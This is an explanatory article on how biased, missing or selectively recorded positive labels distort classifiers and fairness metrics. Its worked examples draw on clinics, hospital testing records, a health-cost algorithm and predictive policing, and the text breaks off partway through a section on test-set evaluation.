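# Fairness of classifiers when positive labels are biased or missing

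## What does it mean for positive labels to be biased or missing?

A binary classifier is a program that sorts people or cases into two classes, such as ill and healthy. Developers train it on past cases whose class has already been recorded, for example as a diagnosis, an arrest or a repaid loan. Research on algorithmic fairness studies whether such a classifier works equally well for different groups, such as women and men, and much of that research assumes the recorded classes are correct and complete. But doctors overlook diseases, and a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. If more true cases go unrecorded in one group than in another, what the classifier learns about that group is distorted, and so are the results of a fairness test that uses the same records.

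The two classes are conventionally called "positive" and "negative". A positive is a person who has the condition or outcome in question, such as a patient with cancer or a borrower who repays. Being classified as positive can help a person, as when it leads to treatment or a loan, or burden them, as when it leads to a fraud investigation.

Most classifiers first use features such as age, symptoms or payment history to compute a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a person is to be positive. The classifier then flags everyone whose score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold flags more positives but also more negatives. Thresholds can differ between groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) corrects unfair scores by giving each group its own threshold, and *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*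 (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) includes group-specific thresholds in its notation from the start.

A person's true label, Y, is 1 if they have the condition and 0 if not, whether or not anyone recorded it. The observed label, S, is the entry in the data, which may be wrong or missing. Bekker and Davis's (2018) survey of the field, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, illustrates the difference with a table of four imaginary patients, two of whom have diabetes. In the realistic version of the table, only the 63-year-old diabetic has a label. The other diabetic, a 34-year-old with fatigue and blurred vision, has a blank label, as do the two healthy patients.

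### A clinic with two groups

Imagine a clinic that serves 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group 100 people have a certain disease. Doctors have diagnosed 80 of the ill people in group A and 50 of those in group B, and they have never diagnosed a healthy person by mistake. The clinic now runs a classifier that picks out 120 people in each group for an examination by a specialist. Suppose, for the moment, that someone knows who is really ill. A confusion matrix sets the classifier's decisions against the true labels:

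| | Group A, flagged | Group A, not flagged | Group B, flagged | Group B, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 75 | 25 | 60 | 40 |
| Healthy | 45 | 855 | 60 | 840 |

Textbooks call the 75 in the first cell "true positives", in the narrow sense of positives that the classifier caught. In the wider sense the phrase covers all 100 ill people in the group, caught or missed, and the true positive rate is the share of them that the classifier flags. The other rates come from the same eight numbers:

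| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | ill and flagged ÷ all ill | 75/100 = 75% | 60/100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | healthy and flagged ÷ all healthy | 45/900 = 5% | 60/900 = 6.7% |
| Precision | ill and flagged ÷ all flagged | 75/120 = 62.5% | 60/120 = 50% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ everyone | 930/1,000 = 93% | 900/1,000 = 90% |

The false discovery rate, which is one minus precision, is 37.5% in group A and 50% in group B. Accuracy across both groups is 91.5%, but a program that never flagged anyone would reach 90%, because nine in ten people are healthy. In group B the classifier is no more accurate than that program, although it finds 60 ill people whom the program would miss.

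The share of a group that is truly positive is its base rate, here 10% in both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that ties the base rate p to the other quantities:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

For group B, the right-hand side is 1/9 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%, which matches the table. Any three of the four quantities determine the fourth, which is why some definitions of fairness conflict when base rates differ.

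Suppose we have only the clinic's file, which shows who was diagnosed but not who is ill. If the classifier catches diagnosed and undiagnosed patients equally often, 30 of the 60 ill people it flagged in group B have a diagnosis, and the other 30 look like false alarms. Measured precision in group B is then 30/120, or 25%, half its real value. In group A it is 60/120, or 50%, instead of 62.5%. The measured true positive rate is still correct (30 of the 50 diagnosed patients in group B is 60%), but only because we assumed that the classifier catches both kinds of patient equally often. If it had learned to recognize mainly the kind of patient whom doctors diagnose, its measured true positive rate would be higher than its real one.

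### Positives recorded as negatives

A true positive can be wrongly recorded as a negative. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, model this by turning each true positive in the disadvantaged group into a recorded negative with a fixed probability, while all other labels stay correct. For the clinic's group B, that probability would be one half. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) simulates underdiagnosis in medical images the same way, relabeling a random 25% of one group's positives as negative.

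Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, allow label errors in both directions, at rates that depend on both the true class and the group. In one of their toy examples, a group's true positives are all labeled correctly, but each true negative has a 70% chance of being labeled positive. Such errors are a concern when the label is an accusation, and Wang and colleagues point to crowdsourced labels of criminal activity, which err systematically against certain racial groups. In general, label bias means that errors in the observed labels are more frequent in one group than in another. If a missing diagnosis is read as a finding of good health, the clinic is a simple example, with no errors among the healthy and errors among 20% of the ill in group A and 50% in group B.

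Blum and Stangl also describe under-representation, which is easy to confuse with mislabeling. In under-representation, positives from the disadvantaged group are missing from the dataset altogether. If the clinic lost the files of the 50 undiagnosed patients in group B, it would hold 950 files, 50 of them positive, and every label would be right. If it instead marked those patients as healthy, it would hold 1,000 files, 50 of them positive, but 50 of the recorded negatives would be ill. The apparent base rate is about 5% in both cases, but a learning algorithm faces different problems because only mislabeling contaminates the negatives. Blum and Stangl assume for both defects that the groups' true base rates are equal, as they are in the clinic.

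### Positives left without a label

Many datasets contain no labeled negatives. A medical record lists the diseases that doctors have found but seldom the ones that a patient does not have. In *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records*, 24,625 of 1,329,120 US veterans had a diagnostic code for self-harm, and the codes alone could not show how many of the other 1,304,495 had harmed themselves. Such data are called positive and unlabeled (PU). *Fairness-aware Model-agnostic Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (Wu and He, 2022), which brought fairness into this setting, gives the further example of predicting reoffending, where a person without a new entry in the criminal records may still have offended.

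PU learning assumes that everyone labelled positive is truly positive, that is, P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = 1. According to Bekker and Davis, a person without a label is either truly negative or a positive who was not labelled. The assumption of no false positives is reasonable for a confirmed diagnosis. For criminal records, it depends on how far one trusts an arrest or a conviction as proof of an offence. Where that trust is low, the model of Wang and colleagues fits better because it allows label errors in both directions.

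The clinic's file could count as mislabeled or as PU data, depending on how an analyst interprets a blank. If the analyst treats blanks as "healthy", group B has 50 false negatives. Treating them as "unknown" avoids these errors but leaves the analyst with no confirmed healthy patients to learn from.

The share of true positives that have a label is the label frequency, c = P(S = 1 | Y = 1). Because every label belongs to a true positive, this equals P(S = 1)/P(Y = 1), the recorded rate divided by the base rate. It is 0.8 in group A (8%/10%), 0.5 in group B (5%/10%), and 0.65 over the whole clinic (130/200). In real data, we can count only the recorded rate. A recorded rate of 5% could mean that 10% of people have the disease and doctors diagnose half of them, or that 5% have it and doctors diagnose them all. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical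 conditions*, stress that without further assumptions, we can't tell from the data whether a condition is rare or underreported. Their main example is intimate partner violence, for which they cite an estimate that only about 25% of true cases are diagnosed, with a rate that varies across racial groups.

The usual further assumption is that labels are "selected completely at random": every true positive has the same chance of getting one, whatever their features. In symbols, P(S = 1 | Y = 1, x) = c for every set of features x. The assumption is popular because it makes the problem almost ordinary. The chance that a person has a label is the chance of being positive times the chance that a positive gets a label, so

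P(S = 1 | x) = c × P(Y = 1 | x)

One can therefore treat everyone without a label as negative, train a standard classifier to predict who has a label, and divide its scores by c. Even if c is unknown, the ranking of people from least to most likely positive is correct.

The assumption that every positive is equally likely to be labeled rarely holds in practice. Bekker and Davis consider it natural when the positives were collected separately, as a random sample of all positives. A clinic's records are not such a sample, because whether an ill person sees a doctor depends on income and the severity of symptoms. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) gives a commercial example, in which very active users are more likely to be labeled than less active ones. The weaker assumption for such cases is "selected at random", which, despite its name, lets the chance of a label vary with the features.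 This chance is a function e(x), called the propensity score. A learner can correct for the bias if e(x) is known. Otherwise, it needs another assumption, for example that the positives most similar to negatives are the least likely to be labeled, as with diseases that cause few symptoms.

It matters a great deal for fairness whether the random-labeling assumption covers everyone at once or each group separately. Wu and He use a single label frequency, c, that depends on neither features nor group. This rules out label bias such as that in the clinic, where an ill person's chance of a diagnosis is 0.8 or 0.5 depending on group. Shanmugam and Pierson let each group a have its own label frequency, c_a, and require random labeling only within the group.

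Suppose two patients, one in group A and one in group B, each have a 40% chance of being ill. The label frequency is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so a classifier that uses each patient's group and perfectly predicts the probability of diagnosis scores them at 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A threshold of 0.3 flags the first patient but not the second. Dividing both scores by the clinic-wide label frequency of 0.65 gives 0.49 and 0.31, which are both wrong. Dividing each score by its own group's label frequency gives the correct 0.40 for both. Using a single label frequency for each group still requires a strong assumption, because it implies that doctors are as likely to diagnose a mild case in group B as a severe one.

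### Labels that depend on a decision

Sometimes a label is recorded only if someone makes a particular decision. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge grants release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named this problem and used the same example. Unlike PU data, such records contain genuine negatives, the released defendants who came to court, but they have no labels for defendants who were detained. Medical data can be of either kind. A hospital that keeps its negative test results has selective labels. If it keeps only diagnoses, people who tested negative and people who were never tested are both unlabeled and can't be told apart.

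D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the difficulty from his work for a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed which decision was right when an officer had granted a loan that the automated system would have refused, but there were no such records when the officer had refused a loan that the system would have granted. If there are 100 applicants in the second group, anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid, and the data cannot narrow that range without further assumptions.

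These applicants may not have a true label. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, allow for two readings of a missing label. In the first, the label exists but is hidden, as with an untested patient who either has the disease or does not. In the second, the label is undefined, as with a refused applicant who has neither repaid nor defaulted, unless it is taken to mean what would have happened had the bank approved the loan. D'Amour defines the label in this last way, which requires the outcome to depend only on the decision, not on whether a person or a machine made it.

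A classifier that works on people with labels can fail on people without them, because the two groups may differ. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). The training data came from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for catheterization, and the label was whether a stent or bypass operation followed. They measured the probability that a model scores a random positive above a random negative, for which 0.5 is chance. This probability was 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterized patients, but 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance, among patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test.

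The researchers explain this by noting that some forms of the syndrome do not show on an ECG. Suppose 1,000 people have a normal ECG and 100 of them have such a form. Doctors test 90 of these 100, because of symptoms or blood results, and 45 of the other 900. Two thirds of the tested people are then ill, compared with 10 of the 865 untested. A model trained only on the tested people learns to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign. The comparison in the real data is imperfect because nobody knew which untested patients had the syndrome, so the researchers used serious cardiac events within 30 days as a proxy. But models trained only on forms of the disease visible on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709 on untested patients, which fits the explanation.

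### Four definitions of fairness

Write Ŷ = 1 when the classifier flags a person, and G for the person's group. Demographic parity is the requirement that the classifier flag each group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The clinic satisfies it exactly, with 12% on both sides. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, looks only at people who are truly positive and requires equal true positive rates:

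P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Here the clinic fails, with 75% against 60%. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where Y = 1 is the favourable outcome, so that people who would repay a loan have an equal chance of getting one. When a flag brings an investigation, the innocent people caught up in it matter at least as much, and equal opportunity places no limit on how unevenly they fall across the groups. Equalized odds does, because it also requires equal false positive rates:

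P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The clinic fails on both counts, since its false positive rates are 5% and 6.7%. Equal precision, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, turns the condition around. It starts from the people whom the classifier flagged and requires that the same share of them be truly positive:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

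With 62.5% against 50%, the clinic fails this too.

Every one of these formulas except the first, demographic parity, uses Y. Checking demographic parity requires only knowing who was flagged and which group each person belongs to, so it is attractive when true labels are unavailable. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) gives this reason for adopting it. However, demographic parity doesn't measure whether the classifier flags the right people. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. They add that it rules out even a perfect classifier when base rates differ. In the clinic example, the flag rates are equal, but the classifier misses 25 patients in group A and 40 in group B.

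Computing the other definitions only on people who have labels doesn't solve the problem either. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that with selective labels, the gap in equal opportunity measured among accepted applicants is always zero. This is because everyone in that sample was accepted, so the true positive rate is 100% in each group, however many good applicants from one of them the lender turned away.

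Hardt and colleagues assume that whoever applies their definitions has data on features, group and true outcome. The clinic doesn't have the true outcomes. Its file holds 80 diagnoses in group A, 50 in group B and 1,870 blanks, and it doesn't show which 70 blanks belong to ill people. Three of the four definitions use Y, but the file contains only S. An analyst who substitutes S for Y measures how the classifier treats diagnosed patients and counts the undiagnosed ones, 20 in group A and 50 in group B, as healthy.

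## Why are more true cases missing in some groups than in others?

In the imaginary clinic, doctors had diagnosed 80% of the ill people in group A and 50% of those in group B. In real records, such gaps arise when doctors test one group less, victims in one district seldom call the police, or investigators search some places harder than others. People who assign labels by judgment can also miss more true cases in one group than in another. Sometimes nobody records the outcome itself, so developers substitute something easier to count, such as medical spending.

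### Unequal testing

Developers of medical classifiers often take their labels from laboratory tests. A patient with a positive result counts as positive, and everyone else, including untested patients, counts as negative. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe this practice in models for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and for infections caught in hospital. Developers usually justify it by saying that a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the few patients whom doctors test.

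The causal model of Chang and colleagues has five variables. In the notation used so far, they are the group G, the features X, the true label Y, the observed label S, and T, which is 1 if a doctor tests the patient. Both the group and the features influence the decision to test. The features determine the risk of disease, and in some versions the group affects the features or the risk as well. The observed label follows from the test and the true label:

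S = T × Y

A patient is therefore recorded as positive only if they are both ill and tested. The model assumes that tests are accurate and that the features include every direct cause of the disease.

This way of labeling can create a feedback loop. If doctors don't test an ill patient from group B, developers record the patient as negative. A model trained on many such records gives similar patients low scores. Doctors who trust the scores then order fewer tests for those patients, so the next training set has more ill patients labeled negative.

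Chang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of inequality in testing. Disparate censorship is any difference in testing rates between groups. Doctors undertest group B relative to group A if, at some level of risk, they are less likely to test a person from B than an equally at-risk person from A. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B are at high risk, and doctors test 90% of high-risk people and 10% of low-risk people in both groups. They test 18% of group A and 50% of group B, which is disparate censorship without undertesting. If they instead test only 30% of high-risk people and 6% of low-risk people in group B, they test 18% of each group, so there is no disparate censorship, but they undertest group B at both levels of risk.

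A follow-up, *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024), describes disparate censorship as a double standard in collecting labels, which can arise outside health care wherever a biased decision affects who gets a label. Under the causal model, training only on tested people could recover the true risk, but only if the features include everything that affects both testing and disease. In the electrocardiogram study by Schubert and colleagues, doctors had symptoms and blood results that the models lacked, and models trained on tested patients failed on untested patients.

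### When unequal testing distorts the ranking

A hospital with few places in a program may offer them to the patients with the highest scores, so Chang and colleagues study whether a model ranks patients correctly. They calculate the probability that the model scores a random positive above a random negative, both within each group and with the positive from one group and the negative from the other. A ranking gap exists if the within-group probabilities differ, or if the cross-group probability changes when the groups are switched.

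If two groups have the same distribution of features, and the same features indicate the same risk in both, no gap arises even when doctors undertest one group. The model can't tell the groups apart, so one group's missing labels distort both groups' scores equally. Experiments on medical images in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* fit this result. When the images revealed little about a patient's group, simulated underdiagnosis caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy compared with training on clean labels. The easier the groups were to tell apart, the more accuracy the underdiagnosed group lost. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) likewise found label bias especially harmful when combined with proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group.

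Now suppose the same features still mean the same risk, but one group has more people with high-risk features. The effect of undertesting then depends on which group doctors undertest. For example, suppose everyone at two levels of severity is ill, and the higher-risk group makes up 50% of people at the lower level and 80% at the higher. If doctors test only 5% of the higher-risk group but everyone in the other group, the records show illness in 52.5% of people at the lower level and 24% at the higher. A model trained on these records gives the sicker people lower scores. If doctors instead test only 5% of the lower-risk group and everyone in the higher-risk group, the recorded rates are 52.5% and 81%, which is the correct order.

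Chang and colleagues prove that, under some strong assumptions, undertesting the lower-risk group leaves no ranking gap in the long run. They also simulated cases the proof does not cover. When they undertested the higher-risk group, the gaps grew with the degree of undertesting. When they undertested the lower-risk group, which also had fewer positives to miss, the within-group gap was at most 0.01 and the cross-group gap was 0.04 to 0.06.

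The more harmful pattern can occur in practice, as with transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* reports that the disease was about five times as common among Black patients as among others in one US health system, and that Black patients in the United States also have a disproportionate share of missed and delayed diagnoses. The study nevertheless assessed the risk of harm from algorithmic bias as low for the screening models it examined.

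The same features can also mean different risks in different groups. Heart attacks, for example, may present differently in women and men. Chang and colleagues prove that there is no gap in this case if the model knows the patient's group and, within each group, doctors weigh symptoms in proportion to their contribution to the true risk. This holds even if doctors set the threshold for testing too high. Suppose a disease causes mainly chest pain in men and mainly nausea in women. Doctors who test only women with severe nausea miss the milder cases but still find the sickest women, whereas doctors who decide which women to test based on chest pain miss sick and less sick women alike. In the simulations, gaps widened as the testing rule departed further from the true risk.

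These proofs assume that the features separate ill from healthy people perfectly and that doctors use a sharp threshold to decide whom to test, apart from a small chance of testing anyone. Chang and colleagues say it is unclear how far these assumptions hold in practice. Even a model without a ranking gap does not help the patients whom doctors have already failed to diagnose.

### Testing rates in hospital records

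Chang and colleagues looked for disparate censorship in MIMIC-IV, a widely used database from a Boston hospital. They compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients, and counted the admissions with at least one test of each kind:

| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| Blood count with cell types | 31.7% | 28.8% |
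| Basic metabolic panel | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Chest X-ray (2011–2016 only) | 27.6% | 26.6% |
| Blood culture | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| Arterial blood gas | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Troponin T | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| Brain natriuretic peptide | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| D-dimer | 0.21% | 0.25% |

Black patients were tested at significantly lower rates than White patients for seven of the nine tests. The differences for troponin and D-dimer were not significant. This is disparate censorship, but it does not prove undertesting, because the comparison does not account for how ill the patients were. If White patients arrived older or sicker, they would receive more tests under the same medical standard.

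Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, found that differences in age, sex, main complaint and urgency explained much of the testing gap. They studied emergency visits at the same Boston hospital and at Michigan Medicine. In Boston, the median age was 55 for White patients and 46 for Black patients, and White patients' cases were rated more urgent on average. A complete blood count was done for 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients, a gap of 9.1 percentage points. When the researchers paired visits by Black and White patients of the same age, sex, main complaint and urgency rating, the gap was 1.7 points. Matching reversed the gap for troponin, a marker of heart damage, with 17.2% of White patients and 19.3% of Black patients tested. The Michigan results were similar.

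Matching can also hide bias. If nurses underrate the urgency of Black patients' cases, a Black patient may be sicker than the White patient they are matched with. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the urgency rating and got similar results. But they could not observe each patient's actual risk, so the remaining gaps are evidence of undertesting but don't establish how much occurred.

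A study of another test, lactate measurement, found no shortfall for Black patients. Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, examined 15,601 intensive-care patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV. After adjustment for severity and other factors, the odds of having lactate measured on the first day were 1.19 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Women were as likely as men to have a first measurement, but had 6% fewer measurements over their stay. In this one hospital, the direction of the gap depends on the test, the groups compared and the stage of care.

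Infrequent testing can also delay a label. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) treats disease as a process that advances in stages and is seen only when someone orders a test. In simulations, where the true disease stage is known, a standard model underestimated risk in the underdiagnosed group, with 1.34 cases occurring for every one predicted. Correcting for the delay reduced the ratio to 1.02. The researchers also applied the method to records of chronic kidney disease.

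People who see doctors more often have more chances to be tested and diagnosed. In California records studied in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, patients with a recorded Alzheimer's diagnosis had longer records and more visits than patients without one. The researchers expected this difference because most unlabeled patients are probably healthy and younger. More chances for diagnosis could also explain it, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

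### A convenient stand-in for the outcome

A label can be complete and accurate but measure the wrong thing. The best-known case is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the algorithm's scores, medical records and costs for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large hospital in 2013–2015.

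The algorithm did not use race, and it was nearly unbiased in predicting the cost of care. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, above which the program enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

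Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. If a true positive is a patient with complex needs, and the observed label is high spending, then more positives go unrecorded among Black patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport and time off work, and to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors. They cite a randomized trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

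The researchers estimated the effect on enrollment by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the same data, each with a different label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The model trained on chronic conditions was only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

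These results describe one product as it worked a decade ago, but a recent review, *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, still warns that stand-in outcomes may capture access to health care rather than the burden of disease. Unlike missing tests, a bad stand-in is something hospitals can often replace with data they already hold. But the number of recorded chronic conditions is a count of diagnoses, so it will also be too low for patients who seldom see a doctor.

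### Unequal reporting

Police records depend largely on victims reporting crimes. A US survey from 2018 suggests that victims report 63% of robberies, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Some victims don't report because they fear revenge, expect the police to find the matter trivial, or have a personal relationship with the offender, as in partner violence.

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) studied how such gaps affect software that predicts where crime will occur. Critics had shown that training on arrests could send police back to the neighborhoods they already patrolled most. Vendors replied that their products used crimes reported by victims. The paper tested whether using victims' reports solved the problem, drawing on a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia,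 which asked whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had reported it. Reporting rates ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts.

In the district of Usaquén, 18% of people had been victims of crime within half a year, and 13% of those victims had gone to the police. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims, and 28% of them had gone to the police. Police files therefore record 2.3% of residents as victims in Usaquén and 3.6% in Kennedy. The recorded rate is more than one and a half times as high in Kennedy, even though Usaquén has more crime per resident.

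The researchers simulated six years of crime in Bogotá and included each crime in the police data with a probability equal to its district's reporting rate. They then trained a model like that of PredPol, a large US vendor, in which each crime temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Every day the model picked 50 hot spots of one square kilometer each. It gave every district about the right number of hot spots when it learned from all crimes. When it learned only from reported crimes, it gave Usaquén an average of 20.4% of its true number of hot spots and Kennedy 126.1%. The minimum true crime rate for a hot spot was 2.7 times as high in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of crimes were reported, as in Kennedy. A much simpler model that averaged past crime counts had similar problems.

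One remedy is to divide each district's predictions by its reporting rate, as dividing by c_a corrected the scores in the clinic. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong places within a district. When victims report only 13% of crimes, much of the difference in reported crimes between one square kilometer and the next is due to chance, and dividing by 0.13 magnifies these differences without correcting them. The correction also used the simulated city's exact reporting rates, which a police force would not have.

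We can't safely guess which groups report crime least. Akpinar and colleagues cite a US study of assaults in which 44% were reported when victim and offender were both Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews evidence that people report more when they see the police as just and legitimate. It also cites an analysis in which neighborhood poverty reduced reporting only among male residents.

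Crimes can also be missing from the data because the police did not record a victim's report. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) distinguishes the victim's decision to report from the officer's decision to record. In Kensington, its example, police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report. Both groups end up with too few recorded crimes, but stricter recording rules might help the first group and better relations with the police might help the second. The researchers still had to treat the two steps as one because police forces seldom release the data needed to separate them.

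More recent work has not closed this gap. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used crime data from Baltimore and applied one reporting rate to all neighborhoods, though it acknowledges that different rates would change the results. A single rate preserves the neighborhoods' relative crime levels on average, so it removes the distortion found in Bogotá. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) instead looks for areas whose records diverge from those of similar areas. Such a divergence can help an auditor decide where to look, but the paper stresses that it is neither an estimate of missing crime nor proof of an unfair cause.

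### Unequal investigation

Some offences have no victim to report them, so the police find them mainly where they look. Lum (2017) illustrated this problem in *Societal Consequences of Biased Data in Predictive Policing* by applying a predictive policing model to drug crimes in Oakland, California. According to Akpinar and colleagues' summary of this line of work, the model would have concentrated police in racial and ethnic minority neighborhoods.

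*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) models one officer and two regions. Each day the officer picks a region at random, with odds that depend on the crimes recorded so far, and discovers crime at that region's true rate. Suppose the odds are proportional to recorded crimes, and the records start with 20 crimes in region A and 10 in region B. If the true rates are equal, the officer goes to A on two thirds of days, so on average two thirds of the new records also come from A, and the initial error persists. If A's true rate is 10% higher, A gets an average of 2.2 new records for each one in B, and the imbalance grows. Based on the true rates, A's fair share of the officer's time would be about 52%.

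The loop can arise without a prejudiced officer, since this one records every crime at the true rate. According to Akpinar and colleagues, earlier theoretical work found that a system can avoid the loop by ignoring crimes that officers discover and using only victims' reports, provided those reports reflect the true crime rates, which they did not in Bogotá.

### Human and machine judgment

Many labels are someone's opinion. A doctor decides whether symptoms amount to a disease, and a moderator decides whether a post is hateful. In a small test of whether human judgment corrects a biased score, the health-cost study found that doctors, along with the program's administrative rules, corrected little of the algorithm's bias. Doctors saw additional information about patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the program. Of the patients who eventually enrolled,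 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been enrolled at random at the same rates within each score band, and 26.9% if the patients with the worst predicted health in each band had been chosen.

Language models, which developers now also use to label data, can miss positives too. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compared language models with human annotators on Bengali social media posts. The models often defaulted to answers such as "No" or "Neutral". On average, they missed 79.9% of the 46 posts that people had marked as hateful and 75.0% of the 35 marked as sarcastic, but only 46.1% of the 184 marked as positive or negative in sentiment. The samples are small, and these figures compare kinds of content, not groups of people. Still, a moderation system trained on such labels would learn to let most hateful posts through, which would harm the groups those posts attack.

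Evidence on differences between groups of people is more mixed. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) measured how often a language model's labels differed from those of individual human annotators from different demographic groups. None of 21 tests across three datasets found a significant difference between groups after correction for multiple testing. In the dataset with the largest gap, the model disagreed with 38% of the labels given by Black annotators and 23% to 30% of those given by other ethnic groups. These figures count every kind of disagreement, so they do not show whether the model missed more positives for one group.

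Language models also sometimes refuse to give a label. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examines their use in guessing people's demographic group from their names, and predicts that refusals will be more frequent for ambiguous names and for some groups. Standard benchmarks leave refusals out of the accuracy figure. If a model labels 80 of 100 names and gets 76 right, its reported accuracy is 95%, although 24 people have a wrong label or none.

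### Who gains and who loses from a missing label

Missing positives can make a model flag fewer people in a group, and whether that hurts the group depends on what a flag leads to. Suppose groups A and B each have 200 people, of whom 100 have a 40% chance of being positive and 100 have a 30% chance. With the clinic's label frequencies of 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B, a model that predicts the observed label gives scores of 0.32 and 0.24 in group A, and 0.20 and 0.15 in group B. If only 200 people can be flagged, the model flags everyone in group A and no one in group B. With true labels, it would flag the 100 people in each group with a 40% chance.

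If the flag brings treatment, group B is harmed. The 40 ill people in group B who should have been treated are not, while 70 people in group A are treated instead of 40. If the flag brings a fraud investigation, as in Amsterdam, the same scores harm group A, even though most of the missing labels are in group B. In group A, 130 innocent people are investigated, compared with 60 if the labels had been complete. Nobody in group B is investigated, including the 70 who committed fraud.

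Whether missing positives harm a group depends on which class is called positive. Ceccon and colleagues always define the positive class as the more desirable outcome, so a higher true positive rate is always good for a group. In COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, their positives are people who did not reoffend. Many other studies count reoffending as positive. Under that convention, if police watch group B more closely, more of its true positives are recorded, and the missing ones are mostly in group A. Members of group A then look safer than they are, and group B is harmed even though its records are more complete.

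Some decisions bring both a benefit and a burden. For example, a police patrol can protect residents from robbery but also subject them to unwanted stops. In the Bogotá simulation, Usaquén would have had far fewer patrols than its crime rate warranted, so some residents would have avoided a stop while others would have gone without protection.

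## Why can test results look fair when the labels miss part of a group?

Developers usually test a classifier on cases held back from training, to check that it hasn't just memorized the training data. These cases normally come from the same files as the training data. If doctors failed to diagnose half of the ill people in group B, about half of the ill people from group B in the test set also have no diagnosis. When the classifier classifies one of these undiagnosed people as healthy, the test counts a correct decision, and when it classifies one as ill, the test counts a false alarm.

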